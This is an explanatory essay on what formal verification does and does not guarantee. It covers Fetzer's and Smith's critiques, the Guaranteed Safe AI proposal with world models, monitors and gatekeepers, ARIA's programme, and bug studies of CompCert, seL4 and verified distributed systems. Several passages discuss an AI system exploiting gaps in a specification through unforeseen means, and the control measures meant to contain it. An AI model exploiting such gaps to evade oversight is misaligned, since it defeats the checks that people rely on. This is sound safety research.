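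In his response, printed below the letter, Fetzer named Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two pioneers of the field, as people who had made such promises. He wrote that compilers and computers are physical systems too, so his argument also applies to verifying them. Physical systems allow only relative verification, he argued, which is not conclusive as absolute verification is. He denied having called verification useless, but objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. By this point, the two sides disagreed more about what supporters of verification had promised than about machines.

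The evidence on those promises is mixed. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to both Fetzer and De Millo and colleagues, McCarthy (1989) says the goal of verification is "to eliminate testing the program on cases". McCarthy, who created the programming language Lisp, helped found the field, so Fetzer had some basis for attributing that ambition to it. But the same draft lists five ways a verified program can fail, from a machine that breaks down to a specification that does not describe what the customer wanted.

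Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who would abandon testing altogether. Physicists also prove theorems about simplified models, and their predictions about real planets are good enough to be useful. Testing is limited too, because a program's success in one case is weak evidence that it will succeed in the next. A driver can judge from a short trip how a car will handle a steep hill, but Paulson compares a program to a car that drives beautifully yet might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. The developers of seL4 use both proof and testing, and their tests cover the kernel's speed and whether its interface is the one they meant to build.

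In the mailing-list post *Fetzer* (2019), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin gives a much shorter refutation of the literal claim that verifying a real program is impossible. He imagines a specification that is logically equivalent to "true". Every program meets it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step. But this doesn't help anyone who needs the program to do something, because a specification that requires anything of a machine can hold only if the machine works.

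Another response is to blame the machine instead of the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports a view that a program is itself a specification for the machine that executes it. On this view, if a processor adds two numbers wrongly, the machine has failed to meet its specification and the theorem about the program remains true, but the user still gets the wrong number.

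Fetzer shows that some risk always remains between the proof and the machine, but not how large it is. His argument covers both faulty chips and faulty compilers, though one may be far more common than the other. People can learn how large these risks are only by watching verified programs run, as they have with CompCert and seL4.

### How a program can meet its specification and still surprise people

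On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report because the system was new, international tension was low, and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. The station had picked up its own radar signals reflected off the rising Moon, which its designers had not anticipated.

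Nobody had proved the Thule system correct, but in *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that a proof would have revealed the problem. Designers base both the program and the specification on a model, a simplified description of the part of the world that the system deals with. If the model leaves out the Moon, so do the program and the specification, and the program can match its specification perfectly despite the omission.

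Every model has to leave things out. A model for calculating drug doses includes the patient's weight but not their taste in music. Some omissions turn out to matter. Traffic lights that responded to the metal in vehicles, for example, often failed to detect bicycles. An action affects the real thing, including whatever the model left out, as an injection affects the whole patient. Smith says that computers, like people and unlike mathematical objects, act in the world, because "we plug them in". A proof concerns the relation between the program and the model, and Smith knew of no theory about the relation between the model and the world.

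For this reason he wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", since a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. He illustrated this with a program that must find two numbers with a given product. Given 14, it may return 1 and 14. If the author then forbids 1, it may return −1 and −14. He also imagined a refrigerator contract that specifies the temperature, power consumption, cost and volume. A manufacturer could fulfil it with a machine that flings projectiles across the kitchen, because nobody thought to exclude that.

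De Millo and colleagues had already made part of this argument. They argued that even if the verifier has made no mistake, the programmer knows that the program is formally correct but not within what limits it will work or what will happen beyond them. The program's requirements began as somebody's informal wishes, and no proof can cover the step from those wishes to a formal text. They also warned that confidence makes failures worse. Their example was Euclid, a programming language for verified software, whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected verified programs to have none.

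Smith's argument does not depend on Fetzer's. Smith mentions faulty chips, but he calls hardware "by far the easiest" level to get right, and the Thule system could have raised its false alarm on a flawless computer. Leveson's views show that a person can reject Fetzer's argument and accept Smith's. She signed the letter against Fetzer, but in a much later column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

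Smith's evidence is limited when an AI system writes the program, because nobody at Thule had searched for a gap in the designers' model and built a program around it. A situation arose that the designers had left out. Yudkowsky's argument concerns an author who might search for such a gap and use it, because it knows things that the people who wrote the specification do not. Thule shows that a program can have unforeseen effects, but it is not an example of a novel means. The two arguments are more worrying together. A human programmer would probably never build the refrigerator that flings projectiles, because common sense fills the gaps in the contract, but an AI system that searches only for something provable has no such reason to avoid it.

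McCarthy thought that people could extend the specification to cover the world outside the program. His example is a program that directs aircraft landing at an airport. One specification, which he calls illocutionary, relates the messages the program receives to the instructions it sends. People can prove from the program's text alone that it meets this specification. Another, the perlocutionary specification, requires the aircraft to land safely. The terms come from the philosophy of language, where they distinguish ordering someone to do something from getting them to do it.

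A proof of safe landing needs assumptions about sensors and radio links. It must also assume that the aircraft work, that pilots obey instructions, and that every aircraft uses the system. McCarthy argued that safe landing could be proved with a mathematical theory of all these. The proof would be only as good as the theory. The radar station at Thule mistook the Moon for a missile, but designers whose theory of radar left out the Moon could have proved that the station would never make such a mistake.

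## The case for proving a program's effects as well as its code

A third group of researchers agrees that a proof about a program's text may cover few of the things that happen when it runs. They would still run the program, but only if its surroundings were also described mathematically and it were proved to keep people safe in them. McCarthy had a similar idea for aircraft landing at an airport. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes this approach for advanced AI in general.

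### The three parts of the proof

Without a description of the surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues point out, people can verify only how a program's outputs relate to its inputs. To verify how outcomes relate to inputs, they combine three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
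- A verifier establishes how well the system meets the specification within the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

In the formal definition, the system follows a policy π, a rule that chooses each action, possibly at random, based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ gives every pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result is within a range that people have chosen to allow.

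The model returns a set of distributions because people often don't know the probabilities. For example, nobody knows how likely a particular person is to step in front of a robot. The model can instead list the things the person might do, and the verifier then has to prove that the specification holds for each one.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. At level 9, the verifier gives a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the case where that limit is zero. These limits hold "relative to the world model", so the definition also requires the model to include every future effect that matters to the safety specification.

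### A proof about a heated room

Suppose an AI system writes the program for an electric heater in a room that has to stay between 18 and 24 degrees. Every five minutes, the program reads the temperature and switches the heater on if the reading is below 21 degrees and off otherwise.

A simple world model adds the physics of the room, which a proof about this code alone would not cover. In the model, the room loses between 0 and 0.5 degrees every five minutes, and the heater adds 1 degree every five minutes while it is on. The model also assumes that the thermometer and the switch work, and that the room's temperature starts within the range. The temperature therefore rises by 0.5 to 1 degree in five minutes with the heater on, and falls by at most 0.5 degrees with it off.

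| Reading now | Heater | Change in five minutes | Next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 18 to just under 21 | On | Rises by 0.5 to 1 | From 18.5 to just under 22 |
| From 21 to 24 | Off | Falls by 0 to 0.5 | From 20.5 to 24 |

If one reading is within the permitted range, the next one is too. The temperature never reverses direction between readings, so it cannot leave the range and return before the next reading. Since the room starts within the range, it stays there as long as the model holds. The argument works like a loop invariant, except that each step depends partly on physics.

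Now somebody opens a window when the room is at 20 degrees, and the heat loss rises to 1.5 degrees per five minutes. The heater is already on but replaces only 1 degree of that, so the room falls to 18 degrees after 20 minutes and 17.5 after 25. The program ran as written and the proof contains no mistake, but the theorem applies only if the room never loses more than 0.5 degrees in five minutes, which is no longer true.

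If the modeller raised the limit on heat loss to 1.5 degrees, no program could pass, because this heater could not keep up even if it ran all the time. With a heater that adds 2 degrees, the same switching rule works again. From below 21 the room warms by 0.5 to 2 degrees and stays under 23, and from 21 or above it cools to no lower than 19.5. The new certificate covers open windows but not a summer afternoon, because both models assume that the room never gains heat from outside.

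A certificate of this kind rules out any novel means that would take the room out of range. The AI system can still choose among all the programs that keep it in range, a freedom that Alice's one-bit design removed. In her post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, another co-author, suggests removing this freedom by also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI system could then only give the one correct answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where that requirement is too strict, she suggests limiting how much information the choice of solution can carry.

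A requirement to prove uniqueness suits a question with one best answer, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, better than it suits a program, because people can nearly always rewrite a program without changing what it does. A commenter on the post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI systems only where they could prove uniqueness.

### When the model is probably right

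People rarely know for certain that a model is right, but they may be able to put an upper bound on the probability that it's wrong. Suppose this probability is at most ε at each step, whatever happened earlier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps in the model, people should expect it to be safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n.

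If someone opens the window in at most one five-minute step out of 10,000, then ε is 0.0001. A day has 288 steps, so the room stays in range all day with a probability of at least 97.2%. This lower bound drops to about 42% over 30 days and to less than 0.01% over a year. The actual probabilities are probably much higher, since opening the window for five minutes seldom makes the room too cold, but nothing in the certificate supports that expectation.

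Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. A shorter period is easier to verify. But renewing a one-day certificate every morning would not improve the odds that the guarantee holds all year unless somebody also checked each morning that the model still described the room.

The value of ε comes from outside the proof. Someone might estimate it by counting how often people opened the window last winter, but the estimate fails if those people change their habits or an attacker opens the window to make the room cold. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same objection to relying on tests. A self-driving car may complete a million test miles safely and then become less safe because other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively.

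So they want a monitor that compares the model with what happens while the system runs. In the original heating model, the room always warms when the heater is on. But five minutes after the window opens, the room has cooled by half a degree with the heater on, so the monitor can raise an alarm 15 minutes before the temperature reaches 18 degrees.

An alarm doesn't warm the room, and switching off the main program may make things worse, as it would in a moving car. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also require a backup system that can bring everything to a safe state. In the arrangement Ammann's post describes, the verifier only has to prove that the main program never takes the system beyond the point where a simpler backup can recover it, so the proof needs to cover only a few steps ahead. This suits a heated room, which changes slowly and can be warmed again, but it offers less protection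 where one unforeseen step does permanent harm.

### Whether anyone can write a good enough model

Ammann wrote her post largely in answer to two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can turn the situations people fear most into such a system. He argued that proving a virus harmless would require simulating it inside an entire human body, which is far beyond present science. Even with the right equations, nobody could measure the body in enough detail to start the simulation.

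Part of this dispute is about what the defenders had claimed. Dickson understood them to expect failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the approach does not depend on a 0% failure rate and that the specification may include probabilities of harm.

Ammann answers that a model can be true without being exact. A model that only puts the temperature below 50 degrees is correct on any day colder than that. She calls a model a sound overapproximation if it allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps for more. For the virus, she would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, she can rule out infection without simulating a body. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that it is too hard for current capabilities.

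This is a good answer when people know which quantity matters and are unsure only of its value, but it does not help with a cause that nobody has listed, such as the Moon at Thule. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that reality is "partially unknown", and mentions recently discovered RNA that assembles itself into rectangles in the human gut for no known purpose. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time studying particular threats directly.

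A model that allows for more possibilities can also rule out more programs, as the weak heater showed. A model in which people might do anything would rule out almost every program that deals with people. A commenter below Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. Even a real guarantee would depend on the model, so a monitor that checks the model would still be useful, although the same commenter thought it would be pointless. The need for a monitor does make "guaranteed" misleading, and another commenter, who works on the approach, called the name a misnomer if the method is only one of several layers of protection.

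Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave two further replies. They argue that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such plans are possible, so are sufficiently accurate world models. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. People may also be unable to read whatever model the attacker uses. Their second reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it gives regulators something definite to dispute, but it doesn't make the assumptions more likely to hold.

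The defenders differ on how much biology to put into a proof. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, an AI agent uses a model of how molecules cause disease to verify that the risk from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Omohundro, commenting below Ammann's post, describes a much easier approach, in which a biosafety board lists safe sequences and the synthesis machine refuses to make any others. This approach requires no proofs about the human body, but it relies on the board's judgement.

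Ammann limits her claims in a similar way. She thinks the approach works best in fields that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open. Dickson's objection therefore succeeds against proofs of safety in open settings, at least for now, but not against the narrower uses.

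Hatfield-Dodds doubts that a narrow system would stay narrow, because someone can turn it into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best next action, sends the answer to a robot and repeats. Omohundro would have a gatekeeper check each action before it reaches the robot, as in his plan with Tegmark, but for a robot in an ordinary home that again requires a model of the home and the people in it.

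### ARIA's attempt to put the idea into practice

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding work on these ideas in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as the first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. It originally had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to make AI systems good at using the tools, and applications, including physical ones. According to Ammann's programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the founders hoped that successful applications would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

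ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. It cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025, shortly before applications closed for a phase due to run from early 2026 until the end of the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

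ARIA then cancelled the second phase of physical applications, although first-phase projects could finish as planned. The programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than an ordinary chat service, on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The cancellations removed a planned test of whether the approach works outside software. They were made for reasons of timing and politics, so they are not evidence that anyone tried to prove a physical system safe and failed.

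The main product is an open-source toolkit, which ARIA says is still being built and tested. Ammann wants it to provide a common language for models that combine software with physics and chance, storage that lets many AI agents work on proofs in parallel, and ways for people to inspect the specifications and assumptions. One of the application teams has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is now working with companies on systems that use these models.

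New applications will start with cybersecurity. In the interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The world model for such software can be mostly limits on the inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. That is far simpler than a model of a human body, though attackers will look for whatever the list leaves out.

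Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. She lists as an open question how much AI systems can help with this work, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. If an AI assistant leaves a window out of the world model, a proof checker cannot detect the omission.

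## Whether the running program does what was proved: CompCert and seL4

A proof about a program usually leaves out the compiler that translates it and the operating system that runs it. But these are programs too, and people have proved some of them correct. The best-known examples are CompCert, a C compiler, and seL4, an operating-system kernel. Researchers have looked for faults in both for more than a decade, and their findings give some evidence of how often problems arise in the gap Fetzer described between a proof and a machine.

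### CompCert's theorem

A faulty compiler can turn a correct source program into machine code that gives wrong answers, often without warning. According to CompCert's manual, this hardly matters for everyday software, which has far more bugs of its own. It matters much more when someone has proved the source code correct, because the compiler may then be the most likely source of errors.

Xavier Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes how he and his colleagues dealt with this. They wrote most of the compiler in Coq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean (its developers have since renamed it Rocq), and used Coq to prove a theorem about it. The theorem has two conditions:

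1. The compiler translates the source program without reporting an error.
2. The source program never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

If both hold, then everything observable that the compiled program does is something the source program allows. In symbols, with S for the source program and T for its translation:

S safe ⇒ (for every B, T ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

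"S safe" is the second condition, and "S ⇓ B" means that S can run with the observable behaviour B. The implication goes from T to S because C sometimes gives the compiler a choice, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments. The source program then has several permitted behaviours, and the compiled program need only have one of them. Computer scientists call this relation refinement, meaning that the specification permits everything the implementation can do.

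The first condition allows the compiler to reject programs. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, although nobody could use it. The second condition leaves the programmer to rule out undefined operations. If the source program reads past the end of an array, for example, the theorem does not limit what the compiled program may do. Leroy shows that if the source program is proved to meet its specification and to avoid undefined operations, the compiled program meets the same specification.

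Observable behaviour means the input and output operations a program performs, in order, and whether and how it ends. It excludes running time and memory use. The theorem would therefore still hold if CompCert translated encryption code that always takes the same time into code whose running time depends on the secret key.

The theorem covers all source programs, including harmful ones. If a source program overwrites every file on a disk, the theorem guarantees that the compiled program makes the same writes in the same order, because each write is an output operation. The source program's author has to establish by other means whether it does what anyone wants.

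CompCert translates a program in 15 passes, through eight intermediate languages that become more and more like machine instructions. Each pass has its own proof, because a single proof about the whole compiler would be too large to handle. If the output of every pass refines its input, then the final output refines the original program, so the 15 proofs combine into one. The last proved pass produces the program in assembly language, a readable form of machine code. According to the manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are proved. The rest includes some simplifications at the start and, at the end, assembling and linking, which turn the assembly code into a file that the machine can run.

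### Testing CompCert with random programs

The most thorough outside test of CompCert came from a project to find bugs in C compilers generally. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums they printed. Each checksum was a single number computed from the final values of the program's variables. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the others, that compiler was probably wrong.

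Csmith's method only works if every random program it generates has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where compilers may legitimately differ, and Csmith has to generate programs that don't depend on any of them. Much of the tool's complexity comes from this requirement.

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used compilers. All 11 compilers crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Eleven of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even with optimisation turned off.

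CompCert was one of the 11. The first error that Csmith found in it concerned a function that returns the result of this comparison:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The expression in brackets is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should always return 1. CompCert 1.6 produced code that returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the unproved front end, the part of the compiler that reads the source text and prepares it for translation. Partly because of these bug reports, Leroy extended the proof to cover the faulty conversions between number types.

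Two further bugs came from a gap in the formal model of the PowerPC processor that the proof relied on, not from unproved code. CompCert produced instructions containing a number too large for the 16-bit space available. The model left out this limit, so the proof was valid for a processor that accepts larger numbers. The assembler rejected the instructions, so no faulty program ever ran.

Csmith found many bugs in the other compilers' middle part, which rewrites a program to make it faster, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and its development version was the only compiler they had tested for which Csmith could not find wrong code.

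John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, tested CompCert again after its developers added optimisations. He ran a million random programs through version 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, and found no wrong translations. The same tests exposed a wrong translation in GCC, even with its optimisations off. Replying to Regehr's post, Leroy wrote that Csmith had found a number of "nasty missing cases" in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. These don't contradict the theorem, which applies only when the compiler reports no error.

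These results are strong evidence for the proved passes, but they do not cover the whole language, because in 2011 Csmith could not generate programs that used strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamically allocated memory. Random tests can also miss errors that occur only in rare cases, and some such errors turned up later.

### What CompCert's users still have to trust

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines everything CompCert depends on outside its proof, in the official releases and in two modified versions. One dependency is the proof assistant, Coq, which has had about one critical bug a year on average. Another is the extractor, a tool that translates the Coq code into another language, OCaml. The developers combine the result with handwritten OCaml code to produce the compiler that users run.

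Combining Coq code with OCaml code can produce a program that behaves differently from what was proved about it. In Coq, as in mathematics, a function called twice with the same argument gives the same result. Monniaux and Boulmé declare a function f in Coq and attach OCaml code to it that returns how many times the program has called f. They define z to be true if two calls of f with the same argument give the same result, and false otherwise. The Coq proof that z is true takes only a few words. When the extracted program runs, the first call returns 1 and the second returns 2, so z is false.

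The error in this example is the assumption that the attached code behaves like a mathematical function. The proof checker and the extractor both work correctly. Lean users make a similar assumption when they replace a definition with faster outside code. Monniaux and Boulmé constructed the example as a warning and do not report such a bug in CompCert. But CompCert also calls outside OCaml code, for example to choose which values to keep in the processor's registers, its fastest storage. It uses the answers as suggestions, checks some of them, and does not rely on them to be correct.

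Most of the bugs that people have actually found were in the last step, where unproved code expands some instructions into several simpler ones and prints the result as text. In one of the modified versions, the compiler printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", which gives the opposite result for every bit. The compiler needed that instruction only for an unusual pattern in the source code, so nobody noticed the mistake until someone tested the compiler with random programs. Another bug, in code that copies a block of memory, affected four families of processors. The faulty programs compiled, assembled and linked without error messages.

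Another bug affected a program with two variables of the same name. CompCert used the size of the wrong one and reserved three bytes for a list that should have had four. The proof ensures that the compiled program matches the meaning CompCert assigns to the source, but here that meaning differed from the C standard's.

Monniaux and Boulmé found no problems in the verified parts, and none caused by the extractor or the attached OCaml code. They observe that academic researchers give the extractor and the OCaml code a lot of attention, while most of the real bugs came from long, tedious lists of cases that nobody had tested systematically. They recommend ordinary testing for these lists. They say CompCert releases have many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than usual compilers.

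### How the seL4 proofs fit together

An operating-system kernel has full control of the processor and decides what every other program may do with the machine. If the kernel is faulty, a program may be able to read or change any other program's memory. A microkernel does as little as possible. It switches between programs, passes messages and enforces permissions, while file systems and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. This makes it small enough for people to prove correct. The seL4 microkernel had 8,830 lines of C code in 2013.

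The proof connects several descriptions of the kernel, as Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, explains:

- The abstract specification describes what the kernel does but not how. For example, it requires the scheduler to pick a thread that is ready to run, a thread being a sequence of instructions that the kernel can start and pause.
- The executable specification comes from a version of the kernel in the language Haskell and adds data structures and algorithms. Its scheduler picks the first ready thread with the highest priority.
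- The concrete specification comes from the C code, with all the tricks that make it fast.

Each description refines the one above it, so the C code does only what the abstract specification permits. This also makes later proofs easier. To prove that the kernel never lets a program change data without permission, the seL4 team could reason about the abstract specification, which is shorter and simpler than the C code, and then apply the result to the C code. This method works for proving that the kernel keeps data secret only because the team first removed some of the choices the specification had left open.

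*From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) gives line counts that show roughly how much work the seL4 proofs took. The abstract specification had 4,970 lines. The proof that the C code refines it, finished in 2009, had about 150,000, or 17 lines of proof for every line of C. A proof about changing data added 10,149 lines in 2011, and one about secrets took 27,756 lines in 2013. People wrote these proofs with Isabelle, another proof assistant.

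The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. The developers could have removed this assumption by using CompCert, but Gernot Heiser, who leads the kernel's design, argued against it. CompCert's proof uses a different logic, and he could not be certain that it made the same assumptions about the meaning of C as the seL4 proofs. The developers instead use an ordinary compiler, then use automatic tools to prove that the machine code behaves like the C code. Two of these tools, one of which is Z3, offer less assurance than Isabelle. On processors for which this check is available, users no longer have to trust the compiler or the linker.

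### What the security theorems guarantee

A kernel's specification is long, and few users would know whether it describes what they want. The seL4 team therefore also proved three properties that are easier to understand. According to seL4's overview of its proofs, a program running on the kernel cannot change data without authorisation (integrity), interfere with other programs' access to resources (availability) or learn information from other programs without authorisation (confidentiality).

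The confidentiality theorem is the most intricate. Suppose a computer runs programs in two partitions, A and B, and the rules forbid any information to pass from B to A. Suppose also that there are two copies of this computer, identical in everything that A and the scheduler can see, but with a different secret in B. The theorem states that after both copies take one step, they still look identical to A. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so A never learns anything about the secret. A may find out that B has had its turn, because the schedule is public.

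The 2013 theorem holds only if the computer uses a single processor core, devices cannot write to memory by themselves or interrupt the processor, and the channels between partitions stay fixed. All three properties also depend on the system's configuration. For example, the kernel lets two programs write to each other's memory if they have permission. On some platforms, developers can specify permissions in a formal language, and a verified program sets them up when the computer starts.

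### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines put the kernel into the right starting state |
| Hardware | The processor works as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it |
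| Hardware management | The assembly code handles the processor's caches and address tables correctly |
| Virtual memory | The team has thought of every condition under which memory behaves normally for the kernel |
| Direct memory access | Devices that can write to memory by themselves are absent or behave properly |
| Side channels | The model of the hardware includes every route by which information can leak (for confidentiality only) |

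The team could shorten this list, because it once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct and other research groups have verified assembly code. For virtual memory, the developers admit that users "have to trust us", because Isabelle cannot check whether the list of conditions is complete.

Direct memory access is a more practical concern. A network card, for example, can write incoming data to memory without involving the processor, so a faulty driver could make it overwrite the kernel. The developers say drivers for such devices can and must be verified for the proofs to hold. Someone who runs seL4 with an unverified one doesn't have the guarantee, even if every line of the kernel is correct.

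Hardware can also violate the model's assumptions in ways that nobody had considered when the proofs began. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) give the example of row-hammer attacks, which change memory cells without writing to them. Models used for verification usually assume that only a write to a cell can change it. After a successful attack, the theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to that computer.

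The seL4 developers report that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since they completed the proof in 2009, although they run hundreds of tests after each change and people have used the kernel for over a decade. In the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code: the boot code and the assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. They also found bugs in versions of the kernel without proofs, such as the multicore version. They are reporting on their own work, but the same programmers wrote both the proved and the unproved code, so skill alone cannot explain the difference.

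### Timing channels

The developers know that the last assumption in the table is false. Their model of the hardware does not include time, and programs can leak information through timing.

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than main memory. If two programs share a cache, the first can fill it with its own data, wait for the second to run, and then measure how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means the second program has pushed that item out, which reveals something about the addresses it used. If those addresses depend on a password, the first program learns something about the password. This works even if the programs share no memory or files. In 2018, researchers disclosed the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which used caches in this way to read protected memory on nearly every modern processor.

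Researchers have since built a defence for seL4 called time protection. It gives each group of programs its own part of the cache where the processor allows this, and clears other shared components when the kernel switches between groups. In 2019 tests of the first version, this hid most of what one group did from the others, with little loss of speed. Some timing channels remained because ordinary processors provide no way to close them. Another team then added an instruction to an open-source processor, and in 2023 a version of seL4 that used it eliminated all known channels of this kind.

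Nobody has yet proved that the defence works. The kernel uses the cache whenever it does something for a program, so a proof would have to show, among other things, that the kernel then touches only addresses in the right partition. In November 2025, Liang developed a method for carrying this property from the Haskell version down to the C code, demonstrated it on a small part of the kernel and argued that it would work for the rest. Until someone completes the proof, the evidence that seL4 is protected against timing attacks comes from tests, as it does for any other kernel.

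### What the kernel proofs imply about other programs

The seL4 theorems hold whatever programs run on the kernel, including faulty and hostile ones, so seL4 is useful for running untrusted programs. For example, someone could give an AI-written program permission only to read one file and send messages to one other program. As long as the theorems' assumptions hold, the program cannot change anything beyond what those permissions allow, even by a method nobody foresaw.

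But the theorems do not show that the program does anything useful or harmless with its permissions. Murray and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a computer divided into partitions called Internet, Malware Filter, Audit and Work. Suppose data from the internet can reach the work partition only through the filter. The kernel enforces this rule, but it does not help the filter recognise malware. If the filter lets a dangerous attachment through, seL4 delivers it, and the theorems about the kernel still hold. Similarly, a program with permission to open a valve can open it at the wrong moment.

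Many people have expected more from the seL4 proofs than they provide. Murray and van Oorschot searched Google in February 2018 and counted more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 together with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own website explains why the proofs do not guarantee this. Experts need time to work out what the proofs do guarantee. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reported needing about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to teach it.

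### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

CompCert and seL4 are unusually mature. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three newer, less polished research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet uses Dafny, while Verdi and Chapar use Coq. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. Programmers find the protocols that keep these copies consistent notoriously hard to implement.

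They read the code and specifications, wrote test cases and built a tool that caused trouble of the kind real networks and disks can cause, such as messages that arrive twice and disk writes that stop halfway. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new data, so a crash in between lost both |
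| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to ignore repeated requests |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs. They found many among the known bugs of unverified distributed systems, even mature ones. The proofs, which covered the protocols, had apparently eliminated such bugs from the verified systems.

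The connecting code is typically only a few hundred lines long, but its bugs were serious. Nine of the 11 made servers crash or hang, which is particularly bad in a system meant to keep running. One of these nine also let a client insert extra commands into a request. Verdi marked the end of each command with a line break but did not check whether the client's data contained one, so a client could send what looked like a single key to look up and the server would treat part of it as a second command.

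One crash began in code that Coq had generated from a proved function. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server had to build a list of the requests that the first had missed. The function that built the list called itself once for each item, and it ran out of stack memory. The proof covered the contents of the list but not how much memory the function would need to build it.

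Three systems and 16 bugs are too few for firm percentages. Fonseca and colleagues also focused on the systems' own code and specifications, so their results may understate problems in compilers or operating systems. The pattern within the sample is still plausible, since IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and the researchers found no bugs in its connecting code.

### Bugs at the edges and authors in good faith

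In each of these projects, the known bugs are concentrated at the edges of the proof, where proved code depends on a processor, a disk, a network or someone's idea of what the program is for. To some extent this was inevitable, because a valid proof rules out the errors it covers. But nobody could have known in advance that so few bugs would remain, or that so many of them would be in small, testable pieces of code. For programs written by people, the gap Fetzer described looks manageable.

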